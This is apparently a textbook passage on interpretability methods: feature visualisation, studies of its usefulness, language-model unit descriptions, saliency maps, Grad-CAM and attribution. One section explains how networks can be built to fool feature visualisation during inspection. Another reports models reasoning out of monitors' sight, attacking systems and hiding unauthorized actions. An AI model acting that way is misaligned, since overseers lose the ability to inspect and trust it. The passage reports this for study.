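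One of Landgrebe's own examples suggests that interpretations can be more than subjective. By studying which parts of images influenced a network's output, researchers discovered that it recognised horses from notes printed on the photographs. When they put the same notes on pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. This is a narrow causal finding that anyone can check.

As an alternative to explanation, Landgrebe proposes certifying AI systems the way regulators certify aircraft. Engineers would specify what a system must do, build it from separate parts and test it against the specification. In Landgrebe's example, a chatbot for an electricity company translates each customer's message into logical formulas. A theorem prover then works out what the customer wants, such as to cancel a contract, and fixed rules carry out the request. Messages that match no known request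 go to staff.

The last two steps are readable and always handle the same formulas in the same way. Landgrebe acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the translation is correct. If an earlier step turned "I don't want to cancel" into the formula for cancelling, the prover would reason correctly from that formula but derive the wrong request. In a system that recognises pedestrians, the comparable step is turning pixels into the statement "there is a pedestrian ahead", and engineers have no complete specification to test that step against.

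## Pictures of what units respond to

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee, another task that nobody had fully specified. He drove through city streets while the network learned to match his movements to the camera images, and after a few minutes it took over the steering. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports that when the Humvee reached a bridge, it suddenly swerved to one side, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash.

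The information was spread across the network's weights, so Pomerleau could not look up the cause. He found it by testing the network's responses to many images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the road's direction, a method that failed at the bridge.

Later researchers automated this kind of search with feature visualisation, in which a computer makes or selects an input that strongly activates a chosen unit. If a unit in a steering network responded most strongly to pictures of grass, the engineers would know to test the vehicle on a bridge, where there is no grass, before relying on it.

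### Activation maximisation

The most common way to make such a picture is activation maximisation. Let a(x) be the unit's output, or activation, for an image x. The computer looks for the image that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

while keeping every pixel within its normal range. R(x) is a penalty that is larger for less natural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats one step:

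new x = x + η × (gradient of a − λ × gradient of R)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The method is called gradient ascent because each step goes uphill, towards a higher score. As in the search for adversarial examples, the weights stay fixed and only the pixels change.

We can try this on the first hidden unit of the small network f, which returns x1 + x2. We start the search at (0.2, 0.4) with η = 0.1. Without a penalty, each input rises by 0.1 per step until it reaches its limit of 1, and the unit ends up returning 2. If we add the penalty x1² + x2² with λ = 1, the first step leads to (0.26, 0.42) and the search settles at (0.5, 0.5), where the unit returns 1. The two pictures differ only because of the penalty, since the unit is the same in both searches.

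The second hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is off at (0.2, 0.4) and has zero gradient there, so without a penalty a search that starts at that point never moves.

For image networks, leaving out the penalty produces artificial-looking images with fine, high-frequency patterns, extreme pixel values and scattered fragments of objects, as Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells (2022) describe in *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation*. In 2014 Jeff Clune's team used related techniques to make images that fooled networks. According to Scientific American, a network might classify wiggly lines as a starfish, or black and yellow stripes as a school bus. The same patterns also fooled networks trained on different data. Such images activate the chosen unit, but they don't help much in predicting how it will respond to a photo of a real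 bus.

Researchers therefore use several ways to keep the image natural:

| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Penalise the squares of the pixel values (L2) | Stops a few extreme pixels from dominating |
| Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) | Favours smooth areas over speckle |
| Blur the image between steps | Removes fine, high-frequency patterns |
| Set pixels with little effect on the unit to zero | Leaves the main object on a plain background |
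| Shift or rotate the image slightly between steps | Removes patterns that work only in one exact position |
| Search only among the outputs of an image-generating network | Makes the result resemble a photograph |

Only the first two are penalties in the sense of the formula. Total variation depends on how the pixel values are arranged, while the L2 penalty does not. For example, the pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same L2 penalty, but the first has a total variation of 3 and the second has a total variation of 1.

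The more these methods improve a picture, the harder it is to know how much of it comes from the unit. An image generator could in principle produce an attractive dog for a unit that responds only to fur. Mohamed and colleagues report experiments in which the pictures reflected what the units had learned rather than what the generator tends to produce, but no one can check this from the picture alone.

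### From single units to atlases

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced activation maximisation in 2009. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a different method, deconvolution, which starts from a real image. It keeps one unit's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and passes the result backwards through the layers to the pixels. This shows which parts of that image activated the unit, so the method is closely related to saliency maps.

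Google's DeepDream (2015) also starts from an existing image, such as a flower or a beach, but changes it to increase a unit's activation. If the unit responds to birds, birds begin to appear in faces and buildings. Michael Tyka, one of its developers, compared the results to hallucinations. The program spread quickly online, mostly as a way to make art.

In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues combined several of the methods in the table and produced much clearer pictures. They also made several different pictures for each unit, since one picture may show only one of the things that activate the unit. But they warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

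Activation atlases, which Shan Carter and colleagues published in 2019, show combinations of units. The computer records a layer's activations for many images and arranges them on a map, with similar activations close together. It then divides the map into a grid and makes a picture for the average activation in each cell. A reader can see at a glance what kinds of things a layer distinguishes, though every picture still comes from activation maximisation.

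### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

Clear pictures are useful only if they inform people accurately about the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict activations in InceptionV1. In their study, a "unit" was a whole feature map, meaning one detector applied at every position in the image.

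Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. Some reference images were synthetic pictures made with Olah's method, and others were ordinary photographs. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

With synthetic pictures, people in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them. Experts did no better than beginners, and using units that Olah's team considered especially readable made no significant difference.

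One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the images people judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations of a network are mainly meant to cover its behaviour on natural images. This is reasonable for a car's camera system, but an engineer looking for behaviour that no photograph in the dataset triggers would still need to construct new images.

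Supporters of synthetic pictures had also claimed that these could separate features that usually appear together. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two activates a unit, while a synthetic picture might contain only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with 323 crowd workers. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different place in each with a grey or coloured square, and asked the workers which copy would activate the unit more.

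| Task | Synthetic pictures | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same, second experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 72% | 91% | Not reported |
| The same, second experiment, one strong example | About 65% | 73% | Not reported |
| Choose between two covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

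People did slightly better with synthetic pictures than with no reference images, but not significantly better than with photographs or the other kinds of reference image. The baseline of 60% is better than chance, perhaps because people can often tell which square hides something important without knowing anything about the unit.

In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) examined whether the problem was InceptionV1 itself. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures in every model where they compared the two. Newer models were no easier to understand, and two of the most recent designs did worse than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade older.

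The earlier scores also depended on extreme cases. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the strongest photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of activation, and the weakest with similarly less extreme ones. In the two models they tested, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures and fell sharply with photographs. Top examples, whether real or synthetic, are therefore a poor guide to a unit's ordinary behaviour.

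These results seem at odds with Cammarata's 2026 finding that almost every unit in the last layer of an updated InceptionV1 is easy to interpret. The studies used different networks, and Cammarata also says weak tools made the original InceptionV1's later layers look incoherent. Judging a unit easy to interpret is also less demanding than predicting its activations.

### Networks built to mislead

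More seriously, the pictures can be made to mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualisation produced unrelated pictures, even though the networks handled photographs almost exactly as before.

Their first method used a small circuit. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. The team trained a classifier, E, to return 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation. This is easy, since those images start as noise and never look quite natural. A new unit A can then combine them:

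A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 1, E is 1, so the first term is ReLU(−99) = 0 and the second is 8. A therefore behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation E is 0, the second term disappears, and A behaves like the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

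The team applied this trick to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and made the units display each other's pictures, or the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made a mistake.

A second method needs no classifier. Visualisation usually drives a unit to far higher activations than any photograph does, so the team added units with biases so negative that natural images never activated them. After they did this in one layer of another network, the pictures for all 512 units in that layer were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

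One objection is that somebody built these networks on purpose, and ordinary training would not be expected to produce such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the scenario "may rarely be plausible". The scenario matters most when a regulator inspects a company's model, because the company could have altered the model before the inspection.

They also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The synthetic pictures scored near 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. This result is better evidence against ordinary use of the method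 than the results from deliberately altered networks, but it covers only one network, one visualisation method and units in the last layer.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points reveals little about the rest of it. If someone knows only a unit's strongest and weakest inputs and its outputs for both, no way of predicting the unit's other outputs is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint of those two outputs. In the small network without a penalty, for example, both hidden units of f have the same picture, (1, 1), but at (0.5, 0.5) the first returns 1 and the second returns 0.

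Even if we know that a unit is a plain weighted sum, its minimum and maximum don't always determine its weights when it has more than one input. For inputs between 0 and 1, the sums 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they return 0.9 and 0.1.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which pictures helped people. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them.

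### Descriptions in words

A picture is less useful for a language model, whose inputs are tokens. Researchers instead show people or another model the passages that most strongly activate a unit, or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents automation as a way round the slow work of reading these passages by hand. The standard procedure largely follows OpenAI's 2023 project:

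1. Collect passages that activate the unit, and record its activation at every token.
2. Ask a language model to describe in a sentence what the unit responds to.
3. Give another model only the description, and ask it to predict the unit's activations on other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Step 4 makes these descriptions easier to test than pictures, but a high score can hide errors. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the description missed the weaker response.

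A unit can look simpler than it is if we miss such responses, or more confused if we misread them. Cammarata describes a unit that responded to the *Titanic* but also seemed to respond to unrelated things. It was often detecting that "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text. Another unit first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A description based only on the final examples would be correct but would leave out how they are related.

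Untrained networks can also yield plausible descriptions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and several other tools have given convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same tool on an untrained network is therefore a sensible check.

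Other tools translate the activity of a whole layer into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a Jacobian, a table of gradients that shows how changes in an intermediate layer's numbers affect the model's later values. It averages these tables over many positions in text, then uses the average to turn the layer's current numbers into a list of likely words. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a good reading might include "France" even if the model writes only "Paris".

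Averaging can lose information. The gradient of f with respect to x1 is 1 when the inputs add up to less than 1, and 0 when they add up to more. Its average over the whole input square is 0.5, which is wrong almost everywhere. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a table for each, and combines the tables using learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In tests they describe as preliminary, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. But it still combines the tables into one per layer, so it can't fully adapt to a network whose gradients vary between inputs.

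### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain a model completely by dividing it into readable parts and describing how they work together. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and towards less detailed descriptions of how models think (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

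A complete account had proved difficult to produce. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that its attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, gave satisfying insight in only about a quarter of cases. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

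Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions. Investigators wanted to know what had led to each incident and could not wait for a full explanation of the model.

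## Saliency maps from gradients and feature maps

Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to in general, but an engineer investigating a mistake usually has one image to explain. If a car's camera system misses a pedestrian, the engineer wants to know which parts of that image affected the output. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that a method rates as important to the output. Many methods compute the map from gradients, either at the pixels or at a deep layer of the network.

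### Gradients at the pixels

If a category's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is more complicated, but near any one image its score behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and the gradient gives the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this idea to make saliency maps:

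1. Run the network on the image and choose a category c, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Take the score S_c before softmax. A softmax output can also rise because other categories' scores fall.
3. Calculate the rate at which S_c changes with each number in the image.
4. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Ignore the signs of their three rates and keep the largest.

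For example, a pixel with rates of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a value of 0.5. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) instead adds the three absolute values, which gives 0.8.

The maps contain some information about where objects are, even though the training examples gave only the objects' names. Simonyan's team used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses per image, the method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, whose training included the objects' positions, had an error rate of 29.9%.

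### Why the maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. The speckle may show that the network really depends on scattered pixels, or it may come from instability in the gradient. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

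ReLU units contribute to this because the gradient jumps whenever one switches on or off. Gradients also exaggerate fine ripples in the output. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x) never changes the output by more than 0.001, but its gradient swings between −1 and 1. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency patterns in general.

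Depth can make the problem worse. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed that in a standard ReLU network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with each layer. After ten layers it is below 0.001, so the gradients look like random noise. The result applies to untrained networks, and the team expected training to reduce the effect.

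In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues tested whether the bright pixels in a saliency map must be useful for predicting the label. They replaced a corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random noise, which carried no information about the label. The trained network was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps still marked pixels in the patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks do not filter out irrelevant features, which activate ReLU units and so receive a gradient. The maps may still correctly show that changing the patch would slightly change the score, and they mislead only if a reader takes a bright pixel as evidence for the label.

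Later work found causes in the network's design. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded the corner in ReLU, and networks with rounder corners had smoother maps. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, improved several methods by filtering high frequencies out of the gradient. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) reports that Muzellec and colleagues traced these frequencies mainly to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, and striding, which skips positions.

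### Saturation

A smooth gradient map can still miss important inputs. The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) returns 1 at (1, 1), where both hidden units are on. A small increase in x1 raises both units by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of x2. A gradient map would be blank, although the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1.

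The output has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and small changes to an input no longer affect it. A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a small change from the present input, rather than contribution, which is how much of the output is due to an input. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". By that description, f at (1, 1) would be "looking at" neither input, because both gradients are zero.

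Saturation also occurs in large networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gradually brightened 30 photographs from black and recorded the score that an Inception network gave to each one's top category. All the scores levelled off, most of them by about 20% of normal brightness. The scores before softmax levelled off too, so softmax was not the only cause. They suspected that gradients shrink once a network has learned a feature well. If so, plain gradients may be least informative about the images a network recognises most confidently.

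One photograph in the same study showed a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a score of 0.994. Most of the bright pixels in its gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. When the team blacked out those areas, the score rose to 0.997, so the network did not need them to recognise the camera. This does not prove that they contributed nothing, since changing either input of f to 0 at (1, 1) also leaves the output unchanged.

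### Gradient times input, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

Researchers have modified the plain gradient in several ways. The simplest is to multiply each input by its gradient:

x_i × (gradient of S_c with respect to x_i)

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. At (0.3, 0.1), f returns 0.4 and both gradients are 1, so the products are 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to the output. At (1, 1) both gradients are 0, so both products are still 0. The product is also 0 whenever the input is 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

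Guided backpropagation changes how the computer calculates the gradient. Normally, it starts with a signal of 1 at the output and works backwards through the layers, multiplying by the weights. Suppose a signal R reaches a ReLU unit whose weighted sum was z. Three methods handle it differently:

- The plain gradient passes R on if z > 0.
- Deconvolution, the method Zeiler and Fergus used to visualise units, passes R on if R > 0.
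- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if z > 0 and R > 0.

Otherwise, the unit passes back 0. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the third rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to remove the influence of units that lower the output. The rule produced sharper pictures, but they noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

At (1, 1), guided backpropagation gives both inputs of f a value of 1, because it discards the signal of −1 from the second hidden unit, which would have cancelled the signal from the first. Whether the method avoids saturation in this way depends on how the network is built. The one-unit network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) matches f whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but its hidden unit is off at (1, 1), so guided backpropagation gives both inputs 0. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this form to show that the method does not solve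 saturation. At (0.3, 0.1) the unit is on, but guided backpropagation discards its signal of −1, so both inputs again get 0 even though raising either one would raise the output.

SmoothGrad deals with noise instead of saturation. It adds random noise to the image n times, makes a map M for each copy, and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)] / n

Smilkov and colleagues usually got good results with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They had to judge the maps by eye because nobody knew what a correct map would look like.

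The following table shows the results of applying the methods to f. Each pair gives the values for x1 and x2, and the SmoothGrad noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Method | At (0.3, 0.1) | At (0.5, 0.52) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0, 0 |

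At (0.5, 0.52) the sum is just above 1, where f levels off. About 44% of the noisy copies have a sum below 1 and a gradient of 1, which accounts for SmoothGrad's value. At (1, 1) almost no copies have a sum below 1. Integrated gradients, covered in the next section, handle saturation by adding up gradients between a baseline and the input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that SmoothGrad's average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. This holds only if the maps keep their signs when they are averaged. With or without signs, a smoother map may be less faithful to the original network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between explanations of the smoothed and original models the "explanation gap".

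### Class activation mapping

Guided backpropagation can also fail to distinguish between objects in the same photograph. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used it on a picture of a cat and a dog, and the map for "cat" looked almost the same as the map for "dog".

Class activation mapping (CAM) separates categories better by using the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records one detector's responses across the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that add up each feature map over all positions, then take a weighted sum of the totals:

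S_c = w₁ × (total of map 1) + w₂ × (total of map 2) + …

We can do the additions in a different order. If we first calculate w₁ × (map 1) + w₂ × (map 2) + … at each position, we get a new map. As long as the final layer has no bias, the map's values add up to S_c, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions.

The method works only if nothing else comes between the feature maps and the scores, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them. This usually lowered classification accuracy by 1–2%. In a box-drawing test like the one Simonyan's team entered, Zhou's team had a best error rate of 37.1% with some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes, and 42.9% without them.

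### How Grad-CAM works

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, avoids rebuilding the network by using gradients in place of the final layer's weights:

1. Run the network on the image and take the score S_c before softmax.
2. Calculate the gradient of S_c with respect to every value in the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average α_k is the weight for map k.
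4. Multiply each feature map A_k by its weight and add the results.
5. Replace negative values with 0, so that the map is ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and lay it over the image as a heatmap.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 values, and we want a saliency map for "cat". The first feature map responds to whiskers and the second to floppy ears.

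| Position | Whiskers: value | Whiskers: gradient | Ears: value | Ears: gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 for whiskers and −0.25 for floppy ears. At the top right, for example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The heatmap is brightest at the top left, where the whiskers are.

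Averaging the gradients loses some information. Using the separate gradients at the bottom right would give 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, slight evidence for "cat" that Grad-CAM misses. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other categories, such as the dog at the bottom left. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. They also reversed the signs of the gradients to make a separate map of the regions that count against a category.

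Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer's feature maps are much smaller than the image. In VGG-16, a common image network, they have 14 by 14 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring values but adds no detail. An earlier layer would give a finer map, but its detectors respond to simpler patterns that are less specific to one category.

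Saturation can affect Grad-CAM as well. If the output of the layers after the feature maps has levelled off, all the gradients in step 2 may be close to zero, even when the detectors respond strongly.

To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation map. They then asked 43 online workers which of two objects in a photograph each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61% with the combined maps, which is not much better than guessing.

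### What people use the maps for

Saliency maps are often used to look for shortcuts in a network's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it often classified female doctors as nurses, which suggested that it was relying on gender. The team confirmed this by checking the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and by retraining the network with more female doctors and male nurses but the same number of pictures. Accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

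The same kind of check could help in factory inspection, where a network might recognise faulty parts by the lighting at one workstation instead of their scratches. A saliency map might also have shown earlier that Pomerleau's network was steering by the roadside grass.

Medical researchers have continued to use Grad-CAM since 2025. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the scans about 25% faster. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the same scans twice. A heatmap also shows where the model found a possible tumour, which could help a radiologist even if it doesn't explain the model's reasons. The maps missed or barely highlighted three to five lesions, most of them faint or less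 than 3 mm across.

Doctors can also use the maps to check whether a model is right for a plausible reason. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for images it had classified correctly. In 9% of them, the model appeared to respond to image artefacts, which an accuracy score would not have revealed. In a study of bone tumours, *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, the heatmaps for misclassified X-rays did not highlight the relevant areas. A radiologist could treat such a map as a warning, but only if they already knew which areas were relevant.

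## Dividing an output among the inputs

Gradient maps miss important inputs where the output has saturated, as f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has at (1, 1). Attribution methods avoid this by comparing the input with a reference input, called the baseline, and giving each input a share of the difference in output. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and φᵢ the share of input i, the shares should satisfy

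φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

A bank could use such shares to tell a rejected applicant how much missed payments and a short credit history each lowered their credit score relative to a typical customer's. For f at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the shares must add up to 1.

### Removing one input at a time

The most direct method is to set one input to its baseline value, run the network again and record how far the output falls. For images, researchers call this occlusion. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square and measured the change in activations. Each position of the square requires another run of the network.

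Setting either input alone to 0 leaves f at 1, so both inputs score 0 and the scores don't add up to the output of 1. For the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), setting either input alone to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the total is 2. In both cases the scores correctly describe the effect of removing one input, but they don't divide the output among the inputs.

### Shapley values

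Game theorists had already studied how to divide earnings among players who cooperate. To calculate Shapley values, we add the players one at a time and give each the amount by which the total rises when that player joins. This amount depends on who joined earlier, so we average it over every possible order. In f the inputs are the players:

| Order | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
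| x1, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For n inputs, let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

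The number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs form about a million sets, and the pixels of a 784-pixel image form about 10^236. Calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), so in practice people approximate them.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move all the inputs from the baseline to their actual values together, along a straight line, and add up the gradients on the way:

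φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f, the line consists of the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5 and each input gets 0.5.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With five points, two lie where f is still rising, and each input gets 0.4. The total is then 0.8 instead of 1, so five points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total this way, and found that 20 to 300 points usually brought it within 5% of the correct value.

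They used the method to find faults. One network classified questions by the type of answer they needed, and the name "charles" pushed it towards the "yes or no" type. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical shares even though they had different neighbours. The team traced this to a flaw in the network's layout that made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

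### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass through the network. It replaces each unit's gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its weighted sum:

| Hidden unit of f | Weighted sum, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Output, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
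| Second | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The method then multiplies weights and multipliers along each route from an input to the output, and adds up the routes. If mᵢ is the result for input i, its share is

φᵢ = mᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

In f, the output adds the first unit and subtracts the second, so m₁ = m₂ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each input again gets 0.5.

The three methods can divide the same output differently. At (1, 0.5), Shapley values give x1 and x2 shares of 0.75 and 0.25, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give 0.67 and 0.33.

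Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also works backwards. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and divides this among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Its conservation rule requires every layer's relevance to add up to the same total. In the basic version, unit i receives

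Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼxᵢ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, xᵢ is unit i's output and zⱼ is unit j's weighted sum, including its bias. A small number added to zⱼ prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged.

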